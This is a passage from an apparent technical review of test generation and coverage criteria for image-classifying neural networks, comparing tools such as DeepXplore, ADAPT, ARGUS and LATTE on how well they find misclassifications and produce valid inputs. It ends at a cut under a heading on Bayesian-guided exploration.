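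Kim and colleagues object that the expected order depends on how one measures diversity. Two images may have similar pixels but produce very different activations, or the reverse. To illustrate this, they compared the average activation histograms of the noise suites with those of the CIFAR-10 test set, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Noise suites made from 100 randomly chosen images differed from the test set by 0.00006 on average. Suites made from 100 images in a single cluster of similar ones differed by 0.011, almost 200 times as much.

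This shows that a suite of noisy copies can look much like the full test set by one measure. It is weaker evidence that the two are equally diverse, because rare inputs barely affect an average histogram. If ten of the 10,000 photographs show birds from behind, leaving them out will hardly change the average, but a tester may well want them. Yuan's assumption that 10,000 different photographs are more diverse than noisy copies of 100 seems sensible for most purposes. It is less clear why the large noise suite should rank above the small one, since both consist of the same kind of noisy copies.

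The more basic objection is that coverage, diversity and fault detection are different things. Coverage is how much of a network's behaviour a test suite exercises, diversity is how much the suite's inputs differ from one another, and fault detection is how many underlying causes of error the suite exposes. Suppose a digit classifier fails on 4s with closed tops. A suite of 200 such 4s reveals this fault but has little diversity and covers little of the network's ordinary behaviour. A suite of thousands of neatly written digits covers far more but may reveal no faults. A suite with one bizarre example of each digit is diverse but also leaves most ordinary behaviour untested.

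An adversarial suite reveals more errors than the test set but may cover less, so a criterion that ranks it lower has not necessarily failed. The diversity test has a similar weakness. NLC measures the spread of activations, which gives it an advantage in a test that rewards spread, so doing well there does not show that it finds faults.

The harmless suite is still useful as a control, whether or not it deserves a lower score than the test set. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images raised coverage, but the rise could have come from the errors or just from the altered pixels. If harmless alterations raise coverage under a criterion just as much, the rise is not a sign of errors.

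### How much two mutants prove

Yuan and colleagues assumed that the harmless suite was weaker than the test set because it was a tenth of the size and its alterations caused no errors. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption in the mutant experiment described earlier. The altered suite killed 46 of 101 mutants, and the ordinary test set killed 44. They explain that the alterations push images closer to the boundary between two labels, where a small change in the network can change the prediction.

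DeepCrime, the program that made the mutants, plants a defect in the training code or data and then retrains the network. For example, it might remove or mislabel some of the training images. *MUFF*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), describes how DeepCrime decides whether a suite has killed a mutant. DeepCrime trains 20 copies with the defect, because training involves chance and no two copies turn out the same. It compares their accuracy on the suite with that of several copies trained without the defect. The suite kills the mutant if the difference is large enough and unlikely to be due to chance. A mutant close to either limit could therefore survive if someone repeated the training.

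A gap of two mutants is negligible under these conditions. The evidence for the harmless suite is strongest if it killed the same 44 mutants as the test set and two more. Even then, if each of those two was equally likely to be killed by either suite alone, one suite or the other would kill both half of the time. If the suites overlapped less, with say 12 mutants killed only by the harmless suite and 10 only by the test set, the evidence would be weaker still. The mutants are also not fully independent, since DeepCrime can produce several by applying the same defect at different strengths, such as removing different shares of the training data.

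Even a tie is evidence against the assumption that the harmless suite must be weaker, but the experiment may not have tested the whole assumption. Kim and colleagues altered "the original test set" and do not say how many images the resulting suite contained. If it had 10,000, the two suites were the same size, and the result does not show whether 1,000 altered images can match 10,000 ordinary ones.

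Mutants are also only a substitute for real faults. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with real bugs from four public collections. Mutants with a defect planted before training, like DeepCrime's, resembled the real bugs more closely than mutants made by altering a trained network, which supports using DeepCrime. However, Ahmed and colleagues point out that each DeepCrime mutant contains a single defect, while real faulty networks often have several. Killing a mutant also means detecting that a network was badly trained, which is different from finding the particular images that a finished network gets wrong.

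### Better comparisons and points of agreement

Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of test suites, each containing all the inputs of the one before, so that experimenters know which suite is stronger. They can then measure how much a criterion's score changes with each addition. A monotonic criterion's score cannot fall when a suite grows, so the direction of the change would be uninformative. Experimenters would have to check whether the score rises more when the added inputs reveal more faults.

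The *MUFF* experiments used a pair of suites of this kind. The strong suite was a normal test set, and the weak one contained only the images from that set that the network classified with high confidence. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* used another method to avoid assuming which suites were stronger. It measured the share of inputs that the network got wrong in suites of equal size. It counted these inputs separately from adversarial inputs, because some adversarial inputs fail to fool the network.

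The critics agree with Yuan and colleagues that thresholds distort continuous activations and that the eight requirements are a useful framework, and they confirm that NLC is the only criterion to meet them all. They think NLC may be suitable for comparing test sets in research, apart from the problem that its value can fall. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped develop surprise adequacy, which has no upper limit either. Its developers turned it into a coverage criterion by setting lower and upper limits and dividing the range between them into sections. This restores monotonicity but brings back the settings that NLC was designed to avoid.

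Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could say little against the arithmetic about falling scores and the effect of order, but they could reasonably defend their ranking of the noise suites and their use of the harmless suite as a control.

Kim and colleagues do not dispute the other main experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which they call "properly-designed" but did not repeat. In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide how they altered test inputs. They reported that the resulting inputs were of better quality and exposed more varied errors than those produced using other criteria. But an advantage over NC or KMNC would not show that NLC is a better guide than the network's own confidence scores.

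## Generating tests that raise coverage

Most test generators alter existing inputs until a network gets them wrong, and they need a way to choose the alterations. With gradient guidance, the generator calculates how each pixel affects a number in the network, such as its confidence in the correct label, and changes the pixels to raise or lower that number. With coverage guidance, it favours changes that activate neurons or cover other internal units that earlier tests missed. Both use the network's internals, but only coverage guidance relies on the idea that unexplored internal behaviour contains faults. Many tools combine the two, so finding many errors with such a tool doesn't show that coverage helped.

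### How DeepXplore works

Pei and colleagues introduced NC together with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, so it needs no labels. It starts from a seed, an image that all the networks classify alike, and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one network at random, whose prediction it will try to change.
2. It picks a neuron that no test has activated so far.
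3. It calculates the gradient of an objective, given below.
4. It modifies the gradient to keep the image realistic, multiplies it by a step size and adds the result to the image.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the networks disagree. Then it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to the next seed.

The objective is:

Objective = (sum of the other networks' confidence in label c) − λ1 × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ2 × (activation of the chosen neuron)

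Here c is the label that all the networks gave the seed. Maximising the sum keeps the other networks at that label, and subtracting the chosen network's confidence moves that network away from it. The activation term pushes the unused neuron towards its threshold. The tester sets the weights λ1 and λ2.

Suppose LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 each assign a probability of 0.9 to an image being a 4. DeepXplore picks LeNet-5 and a neuron whose activation is 0. With λ1 at 1 and λ2 at 0.1, the usual values for images, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. After a few steps, the three probabilities might be 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, and the neuron's activation might be 0.5. The objective is then 0.85 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.4, and only a tenth of the increase came from coverage. If LeNet-5 now classifies the image as a 9, DeepXplore saves it.

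Pei and colleagues included the coverage term because a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same underlying mistake in slightly different images. They also thought that high coverage alone might expose few errors, so they pursued both goals.

DeepXplore constrains how the gradient can change an input so that the result stays realistic. Under the lighting constraint, it must change every pixel by the same amount, and the gradient's average determines only whether the image becomes brighter or darker. Other constraints allow a single rectangle over part of the image, like an obstruction in front of the camera, or several small dark patches, like dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

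From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, averaging less than a second each on a laptop. A generator can usually raise NC beyond what ordinary tests reach, but it can't do this for code coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, the full MNIST test set reached an NC of 57.7% on LeNet-1, 76.4% on LeNet-4 and 83.6% on LeNet-5. But on networks that detect malware in PDF files, the ordinary test set already reached 100%, so a generator could not raise NC further.

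### Results with and without the coverage term

Setting λ2 to zero removes coverage from the objective and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. Pei and colleagues ran this comparison three times on MNIST, each time with 2,000 random seeds. Each cell gives the result without the coverage term, then with it:

| Run | Diversity | NC | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
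| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Diversity rose by 7–30% and coverage by little more than one percentage point, while the number of disagreements fell by 10–14%.

Pei and colleagues concluded that even a small rise in coverage makes tests much more diverse, and that the lost disagreements matter less because many of them would have had the same cause. That is possible, but they did not group the disagreements by cause, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coverage term revealed more faults or fewer.

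Pei and colleagues' measure of diversity is also questionable. It is the average distance between a generated image and its seed, measured as the sum of the pixel changes, so it doesn't compare the generated images with one another. They allowed only lighting changes in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a brighter or darker image. The coverage term may simply have made the search take more steps before the networks disagreed.

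The timings fit this explanation. On all five datasets, DeepXplore took longer to find its first disagreement when Pei and colleagues raised λ2 from 0.5 to 3. The time rose from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds on photographs and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds on PDF files.

They also added 100 generated images to the MNIST training data, labeled each with the answer that most of the three LeNets gave, and retrained the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. They did not try images generated without the coverage term, so the improvement could have come entirely from the search for disagreements.

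### DLFuzz, DeepHunter and ADAPT

DLFuzz needs only one network. It alters an image to move the network's output away from its output on the original image and to increase the activations of selected neurons. DeepXplore selects at random from the neurons that no test has activated yet, whereas DLFuzz can favour neurons that earlier tests activated often or rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons close to the activation threshold.

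DeepHunter replaces gradients with random transformations of the image. It keeps the altered images that raise coverage and alters them again. According to Jin and colleagues, it can measure coverage with the finer criteria from *DeepGauge* as well as with NC.

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, found that no fixed rule for selecting neurons worked well on every network. Their tool, ADAPT, learns a rule during testing. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in the last quarter of the layers or has never been active. A rule assigns a weight to each feature and selects the ten neurons whose features have the highest total weight. ADAPT then changes the input along the gradient that increases those neurons' activations. After trying a batch of rules, it takes the ones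 that achieved the highest coverage, mixes their weights, adds random noise and tries the new rules.

### What gradients contribute

ADAPT's evaluation helps to separate the effect of gradients from that of coverage, because Lee and colleagues compared ADAPT with a version that selected neurons at random and with TensorFuzz, a coverage-guided fuzzer that makes random changes without gradients. They used 20 digits, with ten minutes for each, and ten photographs, with an hour for each. The table shows the results when the tools aimed to raise NC. A "wrong label" is a distinct incorrect label for a particular seed, so a thousand altered 4s that are all classified as 9s count once if they come from the same seed.

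| Tool | LeNet-5: adversarial images per seed | LeNet-5: wrong labels | VGG-19: adversarial images per seed | VGG-19: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3,974.5 | 109 | 5,301.0 | 265 |
| DLFuzz, three rules in turn | 183.8 | 45 | 2,131.0 | 100 |
| Random neurons | 225.3 | 39 | 1,135.0 | 56 |
| DeepXplore's rule | 39.0 | 37 | 695.4 | 25 |
| DLFuzz, one rule | 2.0 | 4 | 4,713.2 | 9 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

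TensorFuzz, which does not follow a gradient, found no adversarial images on any of the four networks, even though it ran about 1.7 times as fast as ADAPT. Following a gradient therefore mattered a great deal in these experiments. Aiming the gradient at random neurons produced more adversarial images than DeepXplore's rule of aiming it at uncovered ones in six of the eight combinations of network and criterion.

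However, the version with random neurons still kept only images that covered something new, so coverage still influenced the search. All the tools also had to keep their changes very small, which favours gradients because random changes of that size rarely alter a prediction. A fuzzer that can add fog or heavy blur doesn't have this disadvantage.

Lee and colleagues did find one result in favour of coverage. Coverage was strongly related to the variety of wrong labels, though not to the number of adversarial images. On VGG-19, ranking the tools by NC gave the same order as ranking them by the number of different wrong labels. With one rule, DLFuzz produced thousands of adversarial images per photograph but only nine different wrong labels, because it kept selecting the same highly active neurons and made very similar images. Still, the correlation doesn't show that coverage caused the variety,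 because a search that pushes an image in many directions will tend to reach both new neurons and new labels.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a reason to expect gradients to matter more. It reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. A search aimed at errors can therefore find them almost anywhere, and the paper attributes the earlier successes of coverage-guided testing mainly to that search.

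Internal information can also guide a search without gradients or coverage. Jin and colleagues' tool, DeepSensor, looks for the neurons that contribute most to changes in the network's loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. It estimates a neuron's contribution by setting the neuron to zero along with different groups of other neurons and averaging the effect. It then searches for images that activate as many of these influential neurons as possible.

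Jin and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on data in which 10% of the images had small patches added and wrong labels. In 1,000 tests, DeepSensor produced 757 errors, compared with 204 for DLFuzz, 192 for DeepHunter and 74 for DeepXplore. This suggests that some neurons are better targets than those that tests have not yet covered. However, DeepSensor calculates its targets from the loss, which depends on the output and the correct label, and the experiment did not include a search that used the loss alone.

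### Adding coverage to adversarial attacks

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, reversed DeepXplore's approach. They started with two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term that encourages higher coverage. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the quantity to minimise became:

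α × (attack loss) + (size of the change to the image) + λ × (sum over layers of the distance between the layer's activations and a uniform distribution)

A lower attack loss means the attack is closer to changing the network's prediction. The last term is smaller when the neurons in a layer have similar activations, so minimising it tends to switch on inactive neurons. Varying λ changes how much coverage counts in the search, which remains gradient-based.

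Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks for digits, small colour photographs and steering. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and compared it with the share of successful attacks, the naturalness of the images and the evenness of the predicted labels. Each comparison produced 64 correlations. They tested whether these were strongly positive, which they defined as at least 0.7.

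| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The clearest evidence that coverage reduced the number of errors comes from changing λ. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with λ at zero to 53% at 1, 48% at 100 and 35% at 100,000. But almost any additional goal would compete with the attack's original goal, so a lower success rate does not mean that the newly activated neurons were unrelated to faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted failures without estimating how many faults caused them.

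The correlations with successful attacks were weaker evidence of harm. Averaged across the networks, they were between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, which suggests little relation either way. The coverage term also did not always raise coverage. On one steering network, it lowered NC by an average of 16% at the highest threshold.

The case against coverage is stronger for naturalness. One of the two measures, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features of the generated images with those of the originals and is higher when they look less alike. It tended to rise with NC for both attacks at all four thresholds. In one pair of suites, the distance was 0.10 at an NC of 0.29 and 2.96 at an NC of 0.33.

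Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published code of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, a similar tool for driving images. Many of the resulting driving scenes were completely white but still had their original steering labels. DeepXplore's lighting constraint changes all pixels by the same amount, but evidently doesn't stop the image from becoming too bright to show a road.

The evidence that coverage skews predictions is mixed. The average correlation between NC and evenness was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold, which does not fit the paper's conclusion. A separate experiment supports that conclusion. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise NC by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of them as 8s. Ordinary 8s activate more neurons than most other digits, so altering an image until the network classifies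 it as an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

They warned against making NC the main goal of test generation and recommended combining it with goals such as naturalness and variety of outputs. They did not test criteria such as KMNC or NPC, but any criterion that rewards unusual activations could have the same problem with naturalness.

### Retraining and natural failures

Coverage might still be useful if tests that raise it make better training data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 classifiers of digits and small photographs. They used three attack methods to generate adversarial images for each classifier and retrained it separately on each method's images, which produced another 75 networks. They compared how much the adversarial images raised coverage with how much retraining improved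 robustness, a network's resistance to small adversarial changes.

For almost every coverage criterion, Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the rise in coverage and the gain in robustness after retraining. The exception was TKNC, where larger increases were associated with smaller gains in robustness on the photograph classifiers. So a team could not use the rise in coverage to predict how much a set of tests would help in retraining. However, the images came from ordinary adversarial attacks, not from a generator designed to raise coverage. Each correlation was also based on only 33 or 42 retrained networks of very different designs, which makes a modest relation hard to detect, and some results changed with the type of network.

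Some criteria look more useful when tested on natural inputs. In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 criteria on nine networks and six image datasets, using natural images instead of adversarial ones. Criteria that consider how neurons work together, especially the two versions of NPC, best reflected the diversity of a test suite. For finding images that the network was likely to get wrong, the useful criteria were NBC, SNAC and surprise adequacy, which all compare activations with those from the training data. NBC and SNAC also detected images unlike the training data, with less computation than surprise adequacy.

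These results give coverage a more limited role. A criterion can help testers find unusual images in an existing collection even if generating images to maximise it works badly. The measures that helped most with failures indicate how unfamiliar an input is rather than how many neurons a suite has activated. Wang and colleagues also found that the settings strongly affected how well the criteria worked.

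### Generators from 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2019 and 2020 mostly used neuron coverage (NC) and small adversarial changes, and newer generators address some of the criticisms those experiments raised. But in their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still listed the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, speed up fuzzing by processing many test cases at once. Each case specifies how far every pixel may change and which label the network should keep. The fuzzer alters the images randomly or by following gradients, and prioritizes those that activate new neurons or cause an error. It also scales each step to the allowed range, so if a pixel may vary by 50 and the scale is 0.1, a step changes it by 5.

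On six networks and over 400 test cases, this fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as the one-at-a-time version and found up to four times as many errors. Both versions measure NC the same way, so the gain comes from parallel processing and better step sizes. When testing time is fixed, such engineering changes may matter more than the choice of coverage criterion.

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria in their fuzzer, FuzzInsight. Fuzzing was fastest with latent space class dispersion, which relies mainly on each class's average activations in a chosen layer. Fuzzing took almost nine times as long with NC and almost 25 times as long with KMNC, the slowest.

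They then retrained the networks on some of the generated images. Accuracy on other generated images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by only 0.4 points. The fuzzer collects images that the network gets wrong, which leaves a lot of room for improvement and helps explain the large rise. The gains were similar for all seven criteria, so the realistic alterations, such as fog and blur, may have provided most of the benefit.

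The method for choosing which image to alter next had a clearer effect. With TensorFuzz's method, only 7% of the available images led to an error, because the fuzzer kept returning to the same few. DeepHunter's method raised this to 65%, and a new method that spreads the alterations more evenly reached 78%. Spreading them evenly doesn't in itself require measuring activations.

Other recent generators use other kinds of guidance. *XMutant* (2025) uses techniques that explain a network's decisions, and alters features such as the shape of a digit instead of individual pixels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a wider shift towards generative models, which learn from data what realistic inputs look like and can produce new ones without a seed image.

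## Searching for failures without opening the network

A test generator that can't read activations or gradients can decide how to change an input by using the image itself, the confidence scores the network returns, or a separate model of what realistic images look like. Generators of each kind have matched or beaten white-box tools in published comparisons, but few of those comparisons vary only the information the generator uses.

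### The feature-guided method

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a network is most vulnerable at the parts of an image that stand out to people. Their method searches for adversarial examples as follows:

1. It finds the image's keypoints with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), an older algorithm that does not use neural networks. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and marks spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which is higher if the spot stands out at many levels of blur.
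2. It turns the keypoints into a probability for each pixel. Each keypoint becomes a bell-shaped distribution whose width depends on the keypoint's size. A Gaussian mixture adds these distributions together, weighted by response strength. If an image has two keypoints with strengths of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. (The paper's printed formula multiplies the distributions instead of adding them.)
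3. It treats the search as a game. One player picks a keypoint, and the other picks pixels near it and makes them lighter or darker. They take turns until the network's label changes or the image has changed too much. The reward is 1 divided by the size of the change, so changing 5 values earns 0.2 and changing 10 earns 0.1.
4. It looks for the best moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games.

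The original image is the root of the tree, and each branch is a possible move. The search goes down the tree to a position it has not tried yet, finishes the game from there with random moves, and credits the reward to every move on the way. To choose between moves, it compares their scores:

Score = average reward + √(2 × ln(n) / m)

Here n is the number of times the search has reached the current position, and m is the number of times it has tried the move. Suppose n is 100. A move tried 50 times with an average reward of 0.2 scores 0.63, while a move tried only 4 times with an average of 0.1 scores 1.62. The search therefore tries the second move next. The search needs only the network's label for each altered image, so it uses less information than a method based on confidence scores.

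The second player can help the first, oppose it or choose pixels at random. In the experiments the second player helps, so the two search together for the smallest change that fools the network.

### What the safety guarantee requires

Ordinary testing can't prove that a network has no failures. Wicker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a complete search using their game would find an adversarial example if one existed within a chosen distance of the original image. A complete search that found none would therefore prove that there are none within that distance.

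The network must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that its confidence changes by less than a constant L times the change in the input. The image classifiers in the paper all meet this condition. The game must also change pixels in small enough steps. It can only reach images on a grid, and the steps must be so fine that no adversarial example can lie undetected between them:

Step size ≤ 2 × g / L

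In this formula, g is the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label. If g is 0.1 and L is 10, the steps can be no larger than 0.02, which gives 50 steps between black and white.

In practice, g may be far smaller. Two almost identical images on either side of the boundary between "4" and "9" get different labels but nearly the same confidence scores. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating g from the training and test images, but the smallest gap in a sample can be larger than the true one, which would make the grid too coarse. Their proof also assumes that every image is within half a step of a grid image when the differences in all pixels are added up. This fails if just two pixels are each half a step off, so the grid would have to be finer still.

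The last requirement is a complete search. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has roughly 1,000^20, or 10^60, positions for small images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and roughly 50,000^100, or about 10^470, for ImageNet photographs. No computer can explore a tree of that size, so in practice the search stops at a time limit or after a set number of rounds without improving its best result. The experiments also moved each chosen pixel straight to its lowest or highest value, which gives the coarsest grid possible. Finding no failures in such a search is therefore only weak evidence that the network is safe.

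### Results against gradient-based attacks

Wicker and colleagues ran the game on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, for up to one minute per image. They compared the average number of input values the game changed with published figures for two white-box attacks, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Both attacks use gradients, and JSMA uses them to rank pixels by their influence on the output.

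| Method | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | White-box | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Feature-guided game | Black-box | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, two versions | White-box | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for CW counts changed pixels, whereas the others count changed values. A colour pixel has three values, so CW changed between 5.8 and 17.4 values, and the game may have done better. MNIST images are grey, with one value per pixel, so the comparison is sound, and CW needed clearly smaller changes. It also took much longer. JSMA needs several minutes per image, and CW takes about ten times as long as JSMA.

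The game therefore came fairly close to the best gradient-based attack in much less computing time. CW and JSMA use gradients but don't try to activate unused neurons, so this is evidence about gradients rather than neuron coverage. The experiment also measured how small a change could fool the network, not how many different faults each method found.

A second test used a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image was enough to change the network's label, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then took the roughly 500 images that the network had not labelled green and tried to make it label them green. They succeeded with every image, changing an average of 3.23 values, or about one pixel.

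These failures are alarming but artificial, because a camera will rarely produce exactly the right bright dot in the right place. Hundreds of these failures may also come from a single fault, such as oversensitivity to isolated bright pixels.

### Mixing images in a latent space

Changing individual pixels tends to produce images that look damaged. Many newer generators instead use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on ordinary images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Small changes to the code can alter the shape of a digit or an animal without making the image look damaged.

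Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, built a generator called ARGUS that mixes the codes of two images from different classes:

Mixed code = (1 − λ) × code of the original + λ × code of the other image

Suppose a 4 has the code (2, 0) and a 9 has the code (0, 4). With λ at 0.3, the mixed code is (1.4, 1.2). ARGUS replaces this code with the nearest entries in a codebook learned from real images, then decodes the result. The codebook makes implausible mixtures less likely. During training, two additional networks learn to distinguish altered codes and images from the originals, and the autoencoder learns to produce altered ones that these networks misclassify as originals.

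ARGUS generates images without using the tested network, so the same images can test every new version of it. It does need the training data to build the autoencoder.

Duan and colleagues compared ARGUS with three coverage-guided tools. The table shows the share of altered images that changed the network's label:

| Network | ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | ADAPT | DLFuzz | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
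| LeNet-4 | 23.5% | 45.6% | 18.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 20.9% | 43.8% | 19.6% | 8.4% | 14.2% |
| VGG16 | 30.3% | 55.1% | 43.8% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ResNet18 | 29.4% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| VGG19 | 38.1% | 61.4% | 14.9% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet50 | 36.6% | 62.8% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 9.3% |

With λ at 0.3, ARGUS had the highest error rate on every network. With λ at 0.1, which gave the most realistic images, ADAPT did better on VGG16 and ResNet18, the two networks for small colour photographs. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much each tool may change an image. The experiment used only ten starting images per dataset, although each tool altered each of them 30,000 times.

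The method of altering images seems to have mattered more than access to the neurons. Black-box access does not explain ARGUS's advantage, because DiffChaser, another black-box tool in the comparison, had error rates of 1.3% to 10.9%, below all three coverage-guided tools on all six networks. However, DiffChaser was not designed for quite this test, since it searches for inputs on which a network and its compressed version disagree.

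### Following the decision boundary

Confidence scores indicate how close an image is to getting a different label. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) uses them in DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar inputs that the network handles differently. DeepJanus changes a digit by converting it into a line drawing defined by a few control points and moving those points, which keeps the strokes smooth.

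For each image in a pair, the search calculates a margin, which is the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the correct label is "5" and one image scores 0.6 for "5" and 0.3 for "6", its margin is 0.3. If the other image scores 0.4 and 0.5, its margin is −0.1. The product of the margins is negative, so the boundary lies between the two images. The search also favours pairs whose images are close together and that differ from the pairs already found.

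Riccio and Tonella tested two digit classifiers, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. They measured how far the failing images were from a standard digit, expecting the better network to tolerate larger distortions. With DeepJanus, the average distance was 10.60 for the better network and 10.33 for the weaker one, a small but statistically significant difference. With the coverage-guided DLFuzz, the distances were 9.89 and 9.98, and the difference was not significant. DLFuzz is designed to keep its changes small, which may explain this result better than its use of coverage does.

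DeepJanus could also test a complete simulated car by reshaping the road and checking whether the car stayed in its lane, whereas DLFuzz can only alter single camera images. Only 1 of the 142 roads that made the car leave its lane with a well-trained steering network met US guidelines for how sharply a road may bend, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained one. This is useful to an engineer because a failure on a road that nobody would build matters much less.

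*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry, which uses the network's confidence scores to guide a search through an image generator's latent space. Mimicry generates an image, finds the network's second most likely label for it, and gradually blends the image's latent code with one from that class until the image reaches the boundary between the two labels. One survey classifies such methods as "data-box" rather than black-box because training the generator requires data.

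A simpler search can do as well. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which moves an image's code towards the codes of many images from other classes, taking one fixed step towards each. Unlike Mimicry, it doesn't use the network's scores to refine its images. With the same budget of test images, LATTE caused 2,982 label changes on LeNet-4, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry, and 6,284 on ResNet50, compared with 5,429. LATTE was also about four times as fast, because it could process many images at once.

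This evidence suggests that a search can produce many label changes even without confidence scores. But LATTE can move up to halfway towards an image from another class, and halfway between a 4 and a 9, the correct label may have changed too.

### Checking that images keep their labels

Like the fuzzers, most of these generators rely on the assumption that altered images keep their original labels. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed prediction is not always a real error and describe it as a sign of instability.

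In another experiment, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, whose accuracies on the ordinary test set are 99.0% and 98.7%, gave different labels to 2,756 of LATTE's 10,000 digits. They can disagree on at most 2.3% of the ordinary test set, the sum of their error rates. The much higher rate on LATTE's digits may mean that LATTE is good at finding weaknesses, that many of its digits are ambiguous, or both.

Automatic checks usually measure how similar the altered image is to the original. For LATTE, Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained to represent the content of images. On MNIST, the average distance between the original and altered images was 0.11 for LATTE and 0.16 for Mimicry. For ARGUS, Duan and colleagues used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On LeNet-5, it was 0.88 for ARGUS with λ at 0.3, and 0.75 for ADAPT. They also asked ten students to rate 140 altered images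 on a scale from 1 to 4. Images from ARGUS averaged above 3 at every value of λ, while most of the other tools averaged below 2.

The latent-space generators did better on all three checks, but none of the checks tested whether the original label was still correct. A small stroke that closes the top of a 4 hardly changes the image but can turn the digit into a 9.

People can answer this question directly, and their answers are less favourable. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five generators with the help of 220 people. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's labels. Automatic validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid and matched people's judgements 78% of the time. Some valid images no longer fitted their original labels. In the earlier test of DeepJanus,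 people recognised the intended digit in 82 of 90 images misclassified by the weaker network, but in only 69 of 90 misclassified by the better one. This suggests that a larger share of a better network's apparent failures may be unfair tests.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) found larger losses with Mimicry. They first filtered the images automatically by the network's confidence and by similarity to the original. People then accepted 44% to 80% of the MNIST images that passed, depending on the settings. The share was highest when the researchers moved each latent code 40% of the way towards the average code, which makes images more typical but less varied. With that setting, 455 starting points yielded only 20 failures that people accepted.

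Losses of this size could change the ranking of the tools. On VGG16, ARGUS changed the label of 55.1% of images and ADAPT 43.8%. ARGUS would lose its lead if more than about a fifth of its errors were false and all of ADAPT's were genuine. On VGG19, ARGUS has a much larger lead, and three-quarters of its errors would have to be false for it to lose that lead.

### Bayesian-guided exploration

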